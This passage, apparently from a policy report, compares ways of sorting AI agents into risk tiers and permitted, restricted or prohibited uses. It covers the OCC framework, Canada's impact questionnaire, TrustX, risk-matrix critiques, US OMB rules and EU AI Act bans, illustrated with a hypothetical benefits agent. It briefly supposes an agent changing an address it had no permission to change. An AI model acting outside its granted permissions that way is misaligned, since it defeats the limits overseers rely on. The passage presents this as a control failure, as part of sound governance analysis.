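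The purpose component is demanding. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) reports that a bank may describe an agent's limits in testable terms, and that examiners may treat activity outside those limits as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose the benefits agent had no permission to change addresses but fixed an incorrect one. The claimant would be better off, but the ministry would have learned that its limits did not stop the agent.

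For the risk component, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists nine factors that could be relevant:

- the consequence of the decision
- reversibility
- customer and financial impact
- autonomy
- data sensitivity
- explainability
- provenance, which includes whether the model comes from outside
- the scope of permissions
- interdependencies with other systems

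The number of people affected is not listed separately, though it is presumably part of customer impact. Operating volume is listed elsewhere, as a factor that may determine how closely people should supervise the agent.

The OCC then describes four tiers, with tier 1 the most serious. The table summarizes the definitions and examples in Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
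| --- | --- | --- |
| 4: Low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools, code assistance, general questions from staff |
| 3: Moderate | Supports decisions with a human in the loop; limited data sensitivity; reversible | Summaries of internal documents for credit memos, research help |
| 2: High | Acts directly or weighs heavily in a decision; human on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, code assistance that changes internal code or data access |
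| 1: Critical | Acts directly; little or no reversibility; high customer or financial impact; partly or fully autonomous | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |

Code assistance appears in both tier 4 and tier 2. Crowell & Moring conclude that a bank should classify a coding assistant by its permissions and its possible effect on live systems, regardless of its label. Banks that have classified every coding assistant as a "productivity" tool may need to reclassify some of them.

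If the welfare ministry borrowed these tiers, the benefits agent's unsupervised suspensions would probably belong in tier 1 and its letters in tier 2. Suspensions that a caseworker approves are harder to place because they have a human in the loop, as in tier 3, but involve sensitive data and can severely affect the claimant. The profiles describe features that often occur together, and the OCC leaves examiners to use their judgement when those features don't. Canada's federal government instead uses a questionnaire and assigns points to the answers.

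Human oversight is also difficult to use as a feature because it helps set the tier but is itself a control that the tier is supposed to determine. A bank might put an agent in tier 3 because an employee approves its work, then cite the moderate tier as a reason not to check whether the employee reads anything. Crowell & Moring quote the OCC's warning against reducing human roles to "a nominal click" and advise banks that they may need records to prove that oversight worked. A simple safeguard would be to record two tiers for each use, an inherent tier without the human reviewer and a residual tier with the reviewer.

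The OCC's framework sets no enforceable standards for banks. The OCC also does not expect banks to assess themselves with it, as Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports. The analysis in the National Law Review found no mandatory scoring formula or fixed set of controls for each tier. Most of the framework's wording describes what a bank "may" or "could" do.

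Examiners cannot issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that a bank must address, solely because a bank departs from the framework. Crowell & Moring explain that, under rules that took effect two days before the OCC published the framework, examiners need either an actual violation of banking-related law or an imprudent practice that meets set criteria for financial risk. But examiners will probably ask about the features on the list, and a bank that cannot say what its payment agent is allowed to do will probably have difficulty with those questions. The OCC plans to update the framework regularly, so the tiers may change.

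### Fixed tiers or continuous measurements?

Engin and Hand (2025) argue in *Towards Adaptive Categories* that fixed tiers suit agents badly, however carefully officials choose the features. They say the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and that systems change through updates and new data without crossing any line that would prompt reclassification. When several agents work together, authority moves between them, and giving the group a single autonomy level can hide coordination failures. People who nominally oversee a system may also stop influencing it. Engin and Hand cite credit-scoring tools that firms had classified as decision support but that came to make the decisions in practice as reviewers increasingly deferred to them.

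They propose measuring each system continuously on three dimensions:

- **decision authority:** how far the AI, rather than a person, makes the decision
- **process autonomy:** how independently the system operates
- **accountability:** who is responsible when something goes wrong

Officials would use evidence to set thresholds on these dimensions and adjust the thresholds as more evidence arrived, but the dimensions would stay the same. In one illustration, a city introduces an AI system for dispatching emergency services. At first, people make most of the decisions and responsibility is clear. As the city expands its use, the system acts more independently in real time, and responsibility spreads across dispatchers, developers and city managers. A tier based on purpose would not change, because the system's purpose is the same throughout.

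Engin and Hand would keep categories. They compare their approach to body mass index, a continuous measure on which doctors use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". They also warn that changing rules too often creates confusion and may be an overreaction to minor fluctuations. They therefore disagree with the OCC less than it first appears, since the OCC also considers several factors and then assigns tiers. *INSYTE* (2025), another classification scheme, describes AI systems on eight dimensions.

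The argument about context counts against rating models, but much less against rating each use, as the OCC does. It would count more against China's sector-based tiers or the EU's categories where an agent's permissions could change without changing its sector or category.

The argument about gradual change is harder to answer. Suppose caseworkers rejected 12% of the benefits agent's proposed suspensions in January and 1% in June. The agent may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped reading the proposals. If they stopped reading, the agent is in effect making the decisions, even though its permissions, purpose and official autonomy level haven't changed. A ministry would have reason to investigate in March if it tracked the rejection rate, but not if it had recorded only "tier 2, human approval".

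Continuous measurement also has a weakness, because nobody has a good unit for authority or accountability. Body mass index uses kilograms and metres, and lenders can compare their thresholds with records of which borrowers repaid. Officials have no comparable record for agents, so a score of 6.4 for decision authority might look precise but rest on the same judgement as a rating of "high".

The other reply to Engin and Hand is that duties and legal powers need cut-offs. A caseworker either has to approve a suspension or doesn't, and the agent's login either allows suspensions or doesn't. A claimant who appeals needs to know which rule applied on the day the payment stopped, and a regulator that wants to revoke an approval has to show that the firm crossed a defined threshold.

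Some of these lines also mark differences in kind. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy for AI in medicine, from A0, where a system only provides information, to A4, where it manages care adaptively. They assign a level to each pairing of a task and an action. The rules on authorisation change at two points. Between A1 and A2, the system moves from giving advice to preparing actions it could carry out, such as medical orders, and a clinician must authorise each one before release. Between A2 and A3, it begins to act without anyone authorising the particular case.

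The boundary between A2 and A3 is much less arbitrary than a payment limit of £1,000, because it depends on who authorises the case, which has a definite answer. It would also suit the benefits agent, because it separates suspensions a caseworker has approved from those nobody has looked at. Liu and Liu illustrate their scheme only with documented systems and hypothetical scenarios. They say independent evaluators still need to find out whether people classify cases consistently and how the scheme affects care.

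Cut-offs are necessary, but officials lose information if they keep only the resulting label. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) gives an example from the early 2000s, when markets and regulators for a time treated all debt with the top AAA rating as low risk. The rating covered both ordinary corporate bonds and complex securities built from pools of mortgage-related debt, and the two could fail in very different ways. The OCC's tier 2 likewise contains both agents that write to customers and tools that change internal code. An examiner who saw only "tier 2" would not know whether to look for misleading letters or broken software, so officials should keep the ratings for each feature with the tier.

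An agency would be unwise to make its cut-offs as flexible as those in lending, which Engin and Hand use as a model. Lenders tend to relax their cut-offs when the economy grows and tighten them when it shrinks. A safety regulator that did the same would loosen its rules after a quiet period, when officials might have seen no failures only because too little time had passed. An agency could measure agents continuously but change its cut-offs only on announced dates, with published reasons. If an agent's measurements changed sharply between those dates, staff could reassess that agent without changing the cut-offs for the others.

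## How are the ratings combined into a tier, and where can the scoring mislead?

After rating an agent's features, assessors need a rule that turns the ratings into one tier. They can add the ratings, usually giving some more weight than others, or multiply two of them, typically impact and autonomy. They can also let a single severe rating set the tier, however mild the rest are.

The rule for combining ratings can affect the tier as much as the ratings themselves. Suppose an official rates the benefits agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on five features. It gets 3 for impact, 2 for autonomy, and 1 each for its number of tools, its dependence on suppliers and the difficulty of tracing its actions. If the official divides each rule's scale into three equal bands, these ratings can lead to any of three tiers, depending on the rule.

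| Rule | Calculation | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total, with equal weights | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, on a scale from 5 to 15 | Lowest |
| Impact times autonomy | 3 × 2 = 6, on a scale from 1 to 9 | Middle |
| One severe rating fixes the tier | The highest rating is 3 | Top |

### Adding up points: Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they start designing an automated decision system and again before they put it into service. The 28 May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

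| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The score takes four steps:

1. Add the points from the risk questions to get the "raw impact score".
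2. Add the points from the mitigation questions to get the mitigation score.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, which means 62 points or more, take 15% off the raw impact score. Otherwise leave it alone. The result is the "current score".
4. Express the current score as a percentage of the maximum and read off the level. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76%.

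Level IV is the most serious, and the level determines duties such as peer review and human involvement.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* shows where the points come from for a machine-learning model used in employment insurance. The programme generates about 300,000 recalculations of claims a year. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the cases where nothing would change. The department scored the model at 30 points, which made it Level I.

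Eighteen of those 30 points came from questions about data. The department gave the model four points each for using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems. It added only one point for the effect on claimants' economic interests, which it rated as "little to no impact". Yet the worst case it described was a claimant who was due a higher benefit but whose claim the model marked as unchanged. It put the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims at 90%.

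The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat set the maximum raw score at 126 in an earlier version of the questionnaire. If that maximum applied to the employment insurance model, the model scored 23.8%, and three more points would have moved it to Level II. Those points could have come from a harsher rating of the effects on claimants or from a less convenient source of data, because the total counts both equally.

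According to Kaye (2024), in *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Treasury Board team sets the points for each question by judging how significant it is compared with the others. The weights therefore reflect officials' priorities rather than measured harm. Questions about the system itself carried no points in the earlier version and now carry up to 17, so raw totals from different years may not be comparable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a very similar employment insurance tool shows Level II with only 27 points, three fewer than the model at Level I. The two forms have different headings, so they probably come from different versions.

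Adding points can also hide a severe risk among mild answers. Under the current weights, a system with the worst possible answers about both its decision and its impact would get 60 points from those areas, or about 36% of the maximum, which is Level II. To reach Level III, it would need roughly 26 more points from questions about the project, system, algorithm and data.

The questionnaire is also a poor fit for agents, because it collects little information about permissions. The risk questions, as worded in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), cover whether a system will "interface with other IT systems", but not whether it can change anything in them. The answer would be yes both for an agent that reads payment records and for one that can suspend payments.

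### Mitigation and unknown answers

Because the 15% reduction applies in full at a threshold, a single mitigation point can lower a system's tier. A system with a raw score of 49, or 29% of the maximum, stays at Level II if it has 61 mitigation points. With 62, its score falls to 41.65, or 24.6%, and it drops to Level I. The extra point could come from any mitigation question, even one unrelated to the system's main risk.

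Mitigation can lower a system by one level at most, because the reduction never exceeds 15 percentage points and each band is about 25 points wide. Often the level doesn't change at all. Public Services and Procurement Canada published an assessment with a raw score of 54, which the 15% reduction lowered to 46. The system was rated Level II and, if the maximum score was 126, would have been Level II without the reduction too.

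The current score gives the same credit for controls whether they would prevent most of the harm or hardly any, so it measures neither inherent risk nor residual risk. The published results also show the raw score, so a reader can disregard that credit.

The treatment of unknown answers is more worrying. Like the earlier version, the current one tells users to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for risk questions, it gives a department a lower score for not knowing about a risk. If the employment insurance team had not known whether its model used personal information, drew on several sources or connected to other systems, its score would have been at least 12 points lower with no change in the model's actual risk.

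For the benefits agent, a ministry that had never looked into how long the effects of a wrongful suspension last would get the same score as one that had found them to be brief. The 2025 wording partly addresses this in a few places by letting users answer "unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the system's clients or contain biases, and requiring them to explain why. A better general rule would be to give an unknown answer the highest plausible score until the answer is known, which would also give the department a reason to find out.

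### One severe rating: the TrustX framework

A different rule prevents mild ratings from cancelling out a severe one. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, ask assessors to rate an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

- **What it may do:** autonomy, scope of its decisions, authority to act, and control over other agents
- **How far a failure could spread:** the systems it reaches, the "blast radius" of people affected, and reversibility
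- **How problems build up over time:** chained or continuous workflows, and how long it keeps its memory
- **What could happen to data:** sensitivity, harm from combining information, and the routes by which data could leave

An agent goes in tier 3, the most serious, if any dimension gets a 3 or if it operates at level 5 of the autonomy scale by Feng and colleagues, where the user can only observe. Otherwise, it goes in tier 2 if its highest rating is 2. It can be in tier 1 only if every rating is 1.

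Liu and colleagues also calculate the average rating and use 1.5 as a threshold between tiers 1 and 2. This threshold has no effect, because an average of 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2 or more, and one such rating already takes the agent out of tier 1.

The framework illustrates the method with typical profiles of seven kinds of agent. A decision support tool averages only 1.42 but goes in tier 3 because it handles regulated data, such as medical records. A simple total would probably not have put it there. None of the seven profiles falls in tier 1, not even a tool that suggests code as a programmer types, although a separate table in the framework gives tier 1 as the expected tier for that kind of tool.

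When a single rating can determine the tier, one mistaken rating can put an agent in the wrong tier. Liu and colleagues say transaction agents can make payments and purchases, which should mean a 3 for authority to act under their rubric. But their profile gives these agents a 1, the rating for "read-only or advisory". As a result, transaction agents end up in tier 2, below decision support tools that only advise people.

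Errors in the other direction accumulate across dimensions. If an assessor has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a 3 on each dimension, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false 3 among twelve ratings is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Nearly half of the agents that belonged in a lower tier would be placed in the top one.

The strict rule also does little to distinguish between agents within the top tier. The benefits agent would be in tier 3 because benefit records are regulated data. It would stay there even if the ministry removed its most dangerous permission, the power to suspend payments. An agent that only summarised the same records for caseworkers would also be in tier 3.

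Liu and colleagues expect the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They mention ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features. They reply that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one, and that early warnings let developers add safeguards while this is still easy. This is a good reply for dimensions such as reversibility or authority to act, but it is less convincing for memory. An office assistant that remembers a manager's favourite font would get a 3 for keeping long-term memory. A tool could instead let only a few dimensions set the tier on their own and add up the ratings for the rest.

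### Multiplying impact by autonomy

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for agents in financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

- **Impact (I)** runs from 1 to 10. An agent that only looks up information gets 1, and one that makes recommendations to a human decision-maker gets 5. An agent that can write directly to a trading or credit system without human confirmation gets 10.
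- **Autonomy (A)** runs from 1 to 5. At 1, a person approves every action. At 3, a person reviews the action logs once a day. At 5, nobody reviews individual actions.
- **The tool score (T)** adds 0.5 for each tool that reads internal data, 1 for each that reads external data, 2.5 for each that makes reversible changes and 5 for each that makes irreversible ones. It stops at 20.

The highest possible score is 38. Tier 1, the most serious, begins at 75% of that, or 28.5. Tier 2 begins at 40%, or 15.2, and any lower score is tier 3.

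Suppose the benefits agent has an impact of 8, and a supervisor reads its logs every evening, so its autonomy is 3. It can send letters, which staff can't reverse (5 points). It can also suspend payments and update records, which staff can reverse (2.5 points each), and read four internal data sources (0.5 points each). Its tool score is 12, so R = 0.6 × (8 × 3) + 0.4 × 12 = 19.2, which puts it in the middle tier. The table shows how changes to its design affect the result, and the last row shows a more dangerous agent.

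| Agent | I | A | T | R | Tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisor reads the logs daily | 8 | 3 | 12 | 19.2 | 2 |
| Nobody reviews individual actions | 8 | 5 | 12 | 28.8 | 1 |
| The same, with two fewer data sources | 8 | 5 | 11 | 28.4 | 2 |
| Caseworker approves every action | 8 | 1 | 12 | 9.6 | 3 |
| Maximum impact and tools, daily log review | 10 | 3 | 20 | 26.0 | 2 |

The last row is the most serious problem. This agent could make irreversible transfers all day, and a person would read about them only afterwards. It can never reach the top tier, because an agent with an autonomy of 3 can score at most 26. Multiplying the ratings lets moderate autonomy offset the worst possible impact, much as adding up answers lets mild ones offset a severe one.

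The second and third rows show that a small change can move an agent across a cut-off. A fully autonomous agent that suspends people's payments leaves the top tier when it loses read-only access to two databases. The weights matter just as much. If Narayanan and Nagaraj had given the two parts of the formula equal weight and kept the cut-off at 75% of the maximum, the agent in the second row would have scored 26, just below the cut-off of 26.25, and been in tier 2.

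They did design the formula to keep a harmless agent with many tools from looking dangerous. In their example, a document indexer with 60 read-only tools scores 9.2, but would score 32 if the tool points were simply added to the product of impact and autonomy. The tool score can contribute at most 8 points, so it cannot lift an agent out of tier 3 by itself. But it can still decide the tier of an agent already near a cut-off, as the third row shows.

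The impact and autonomy scales also overlap, because an impact of 10 already assumes that no person confirms the action, which autonomy is supposed to measure. If the ministry adds a caseworker, an assessor might lower the autonomy from 5 to 1 and also lower the impact from 8 to 5, reasoning that the agent now only makes recommendations. That would count the caseworker twice. Even if the assessor lowers only the autonomy, the agent falls from the top tier to the bottom one, whether or not the caseworker reads the files.

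Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their wider framework in a simulation with 17 invented agents. It showed how one agent's failure would block others that depend on it, but it could not show whether agents with higher scores do more harm. They say they chose the cap of 20 for the simulation, and that a real organisation would have to calibrate it with operational data.

### Cox's critique of risk matrices

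Most of these faults are older than AI agents. Many organisations use a risk matrix, a table with likelihood categories on one side, severity categories on the other and a risk level in each cell. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) notes that people value these matrices because they are simple, have traffic-light colours and can be used where data are scarce. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that they can put priorities in the wrong order.

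Multiplying ratings can mislead because they are usually ordinal, so they show an order but not how far apart the steps are. An impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, as multiplication assumes. Suppose one agent has an impact of 9 and an autonomy of 2, and another has an impact of 4 and an autonomy of 5. Their products are 18 and 20, so the second appears riskier. But if each step on the impact scale meant a doubling of the loss, the first agent's worst failure would cause 32 times the loss of the second's. When steps stand for equal ratios like this, assessors should add the ratings, because the ratings act as logarithms, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities.

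Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards (for example, less than 10%). Many very different risks end up in the same cell, a fault Cox calls "range compression". Matrices can also give a higher rating to a smaller risk. This is most likely when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the worst events are the rarest, and a matrix can then do worse than random choice.

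For example, suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, values below 0.5 count as "low", and risk is frequency times severity. A two-by-two matrix rates a hazard as low-risk if both values are low, and medium-risk if only one is. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity.

| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Calculated risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
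| A | 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.7 | Medium | 0.035 |

An official who followed the matrix would deal with B first, although A's calculated risk is four times as large. Under these assumptions, every low-rated hazard has a calculated risk at least as high as that of every medium-rated one. Agents may well fit this pattern. For example, the benefits agent might write clumsy letters every day and wrongly suspend hundreds of payments once in several years.

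Redrawing the matrix cannot remove the problem. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on the proof, explains that combinations with equal risk lie on a curve while the cells of a matrix are rectangles, so some cells will always contain points from both sides of the curve. Cox therefore asked only for modest consistency. Every red risk should exceed every green one, a small change should not move a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should get the same colour at the extremes. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one colouring meets these conditions. The top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the rest is yellow.

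That colouring would make a catastrophe green whenever its likelihood was in the lowest category. This result follows mathematically because the lowest category includes probabilities close to zero, but few safety regulators would accept it. Regulators could split the lowest category so that "one in a hundred" and "one in a million" are in separate rows.

Scoring methods without a matrix have similar problems. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) extends the point about range compression to any method that groups values into ranges. It also cites an analysis by Hubbard that found 75% of responses on five-point scales were 3 or 4. If assessors mostly choose between two values, that choice can change the score substantially. In the formula R, moving the benefits agent's autonomy from 3 to 4 adds 4.8 points, as much as its entire set of tools adds.

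Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's argument on Canadian data about twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, a pattern that can produce the worst errors. Range compression was severe, and the largest risk in the "low" category was a thousand times the smallest. But the matrix put the real infections in the right order across categories, and ranking errors appeared only after the researchers added four artificial hazards that fitted the pattern in the data. They concluded that Cox's concern was valid but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

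This is somewhat reassuring for officials who use tiers to separate very dangerous agents from trivial ones. It helps less with the benefits agent, which is close to a cut-off under several of these rules. Twelve infections are also a small sample, and the blood service had frequency estimates for nearly all of them, while a ministry would have to guess the frequencies.

### Tiers stated as probabilities and losses

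One response to Cox is to define the tiers by the quantities themselves. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss this for advanced AI systems. The resulting memo, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), argues that where good estimates are possible, a tier should mean something like "X% chance of Y harm". For example, society might accept an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one, but not a 95% chance of the minor harm or a 5% chance of the serious one.

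The main advantage of estimating the probability of a loss is that officials can see how much a control reduces it. Suppose the welfare ministry reserves its top tier for agents with more than a 1% monthly chance of causing a £500,000 loss. It estimates the chance for its benefits agent at 0.5% to 2%, so officials can't tell whether the agent belongs in that tier. If caseworker approval would prevent 60% of such incidents, the range falls to 0.2% to 0.8%, and even the top of the range is below the 1% threshold. Officials could not learn this from Canada's 15% reduction or from a lower autonomy rating.

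Such tiers also make disagreements easier to settle. When two officials differ over whether a risk is "high", they can use the numbers to find out whether they disagree about its probability or about what is acceptable.

Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers around the cut-offs, so that measurement errors don't put a dangerous system in too low a tier. The buffers should be wider where measurement is poorer, and wider again in the higher tiers. This is sensible, but the top of the ministry's range is four times the bottom, and many new agents will have even vaguer estimates. Buffers wide enough to cover that uncertainty would put most of these agents in the top tier, as the TrustX rule does.

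The memo recommends tiers based on scenarios for harms that numbers cannot capture well enough, because estimates may have unacceptably large error bars or because the harm, such as damage to fundamental rights, may be impossible to quantify. The top tier represents the full harmful scenario, and lower tiers represent partial versions of it. For the benefits agent, a low tier might be one wrongly suspended payment, and the highest might be a mass suspension that staff failed to notice for a month. Officials could recognise the events these tiers describe, but the tiers would not show how likely those events are.

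Checking numerical tiers also requires data on outcomes. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for weather warnings that includes a consistent way to evaluate them, which existing warning matrices often lack. Forecasters can compare each warning with the weather that followed. For AI, Caputo and colleagues expect cybersecurity to be one of the easier areas for this kind of checking, because organisations already report attacks and small incidents are likely to come before large ones.

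Such a record would be slow to build for welfare agents. If the monthly chance of a mass wrongful suspension were 0.5%, one ministry would wait about 17 years on average to see the first. Fifty agencies that ran similar agents and shared their incident reports would wait about four months if their failures were independent. Independence is unlikely if they all used the same model.

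## How are uses sorted into permitted, restricted and prohibited?

A risk tier ranks an agent, but officials must still decide whether to allow its use, such as handling benefit claims, and each of its actions, such as suspending a payment. They can permit a use or an action under ordinary rules, restrict it to stated conditions, or prohibit it.

Approving a use doesn't mean permitting every action the agent could take. A ministry may approve an agent for benefit claims but forbid it to change bank details. A prohibited use also remains prohibited when the agent's individual actions are harmless. For example, an agent that only reads files and writes numbers in a spreadsheet could be producing a social score of a kind that EU law bans.

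Sorting actions separately also saves staff time. If caseworkers spent one minute approving each of the benefits agent's 10,000 daily actions, the work would take 167 hours a day, or about 22 full-time staff. If only suspensions needed approval, and there were 200 a day at five minutes each, three people could do it.

### The US test: is the output a "principal basis"?

The main rules for US federal agencies come from OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), the memorandum numbered M-25-21. It classes AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services. High-impact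 uses are restricted, since agencies must follow minimum practices to proceed with them. The memorandum does not list prohibited uses, but an agency must stop using AI if it cannot properly reduce the risk.

The word "a" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so a recommendation from the benefits agent could count even if the caseworker also interviewed the claimant. The memorandum does not specify how much weight an output must carry to be "principal". Under the memorandum, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency cannot avoid the category merely by adding a reviewer.

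The memorandum also lists 15 categories of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. They include medical diagnosis, risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, immigration risk assessments and federal hiring. The public benefits category covers applications, continued eligibility, fraud detection and penalties, so the benefits agent would probably qualify on several grounds. A use outside the list is still high-impact if it meets the definition.

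An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing why the use does not meet the definition and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the official at any time. OMB can ask to see the document, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. Outsiders can dispute those reasons, but the agency that wants to use the AI still decides whether the use meets the definition. The presumption also applies only to AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision, which is often disputed. An agency could argue that its agent merely assists staff, so the presumption never applied.

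If the use is high-impact, the agency must follow seven minimum practices.

| Minimum practice | What it might mean for the benefits agent |
| --- | --- |
| Testing before deployment | Run the agent on past claims and count the wrongful suspensions |
| Impact assessment | Complete the assessment and have a named person accept the risk |
| Ongoing monitoring | Look for rising errors and for changes in the data or the claimants |
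| Training for operators | Teach caseworkers which mistakes the agent tends to make |
| Human oversight and a fail-safe | Stop all suspensions if their number suddenly jumps |
| Human review and appeal | Let a claimant quickly get a person to reconsider |
| Feedback from users and the public | Ask claimants and caseworkers about problems |

Some of these duties are conditional. Agencies must provide a fail-safe only "when practicable" and appeals only "when appropriate", which leaves them room to do little.

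Agencies can also avoid some of the practices through waivers and pilots. A chief AI officer may waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. People affected should be able to opt out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. The memorandum doesn't define "limited", so a ministry could test the benefits agent on several thousand claimants and call it a pilot, even though a wrongly suspended payment would hurt them just as much as it would in full deployment.

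The definition of AI leaves another gap because it excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. The ten-line program that suspends claims after 21 days would therefore be exempt, however many payments it stopped.

Agencies were still applying the memorandum in the second half of 2026. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* reports that a Treasury watchdog audited the IRS against it, and that the IRS agreed to finish its missing impact assessments by November 2026. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) also cites the memorandum in a directive that took effect in September.

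### National security and prohibitions that officials can waive

M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and its rules on high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies. The Biden administration's 2024 framework for AI in national security barred agencies from some uses outright, such as removing human control over actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

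*Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a new presidential memorandum, issued in June 2026, calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directs agencies to guard advanced models and data centres from foreign adversaries. Neither aim shows whether the 2024 prohibitions still apply, so officials should check the current text before assuming either way.

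MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the DHS directive covers the department's intelligence offices and national security systems. The directive prohibits staff from relying solely on AI outputs to arrest or search people, impose civil penalties or deny government benefits. It also keeps a ban on improper large-scale surveillance. But the September revision lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions.

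In FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that such a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and requires no notice to Congress or the public. The waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so it cannot cancel M-25-21, and the officer must document the reasons. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center says a competent officer could explain away any tension with other policies. Her concern seems justified, because the officer works for the department that wants the waiver. In practice, these uses are restricted, and one official can permit them by signing a waiver.

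### The EU's prohibited practices

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the EU law of that name, lists nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting an individual's risk of committing a crime
- scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
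- recognising emotions in workplaces and schools
- using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places
- generating sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

The bans are narrower than their short names suggest. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the Act with its July 2026 amendments, shows that the ban on social scoring has a two-part test. It applies when an AI system evaluates people over time from their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. If the benefits agent counted a claimant's late replies and a housing office used the count to refuse a flat, the practice would probably meet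 the test, but sending a reminder letter after one missed deadline would not.

The ban on crime prediction also matters to a welfare ministry, because benefit fraud can be a crime. The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. It does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. An agent could help an investigator examine undeclared wages in a payroll record, but could not label someone a likely criminal because of their age and postcode.

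Even some EU prohibitions are closer to restrictions. Police may use real-time biometric identification for specific purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. They normally need prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start without it, but they must request it within 24 hours and stop immediately if it is refused. This is a much stronger safeguard than the DHS waiver because someone outside the police decides.

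### The high-risk list and the exemption for narrow tasks

The EU restricts high-risk uses. The provider, usually the company or authority that developed the system, must meet requirements such as risk management, testing and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists uses in eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. One listed use is evaluating people's eligibility for essential public benefits and granting or denying those benefits, which closely fits the benefits agent.

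Unlike the US list, Annex III is exhaustive, so a harmful new use stays outside it until the Commission adds it. When considering an addition, the Commission must weigh features such as autonomy, reversibility and how far people depend on the outcome. But a system already covered by the list stays in the category even if the provider shows that the system's actions are reversible.

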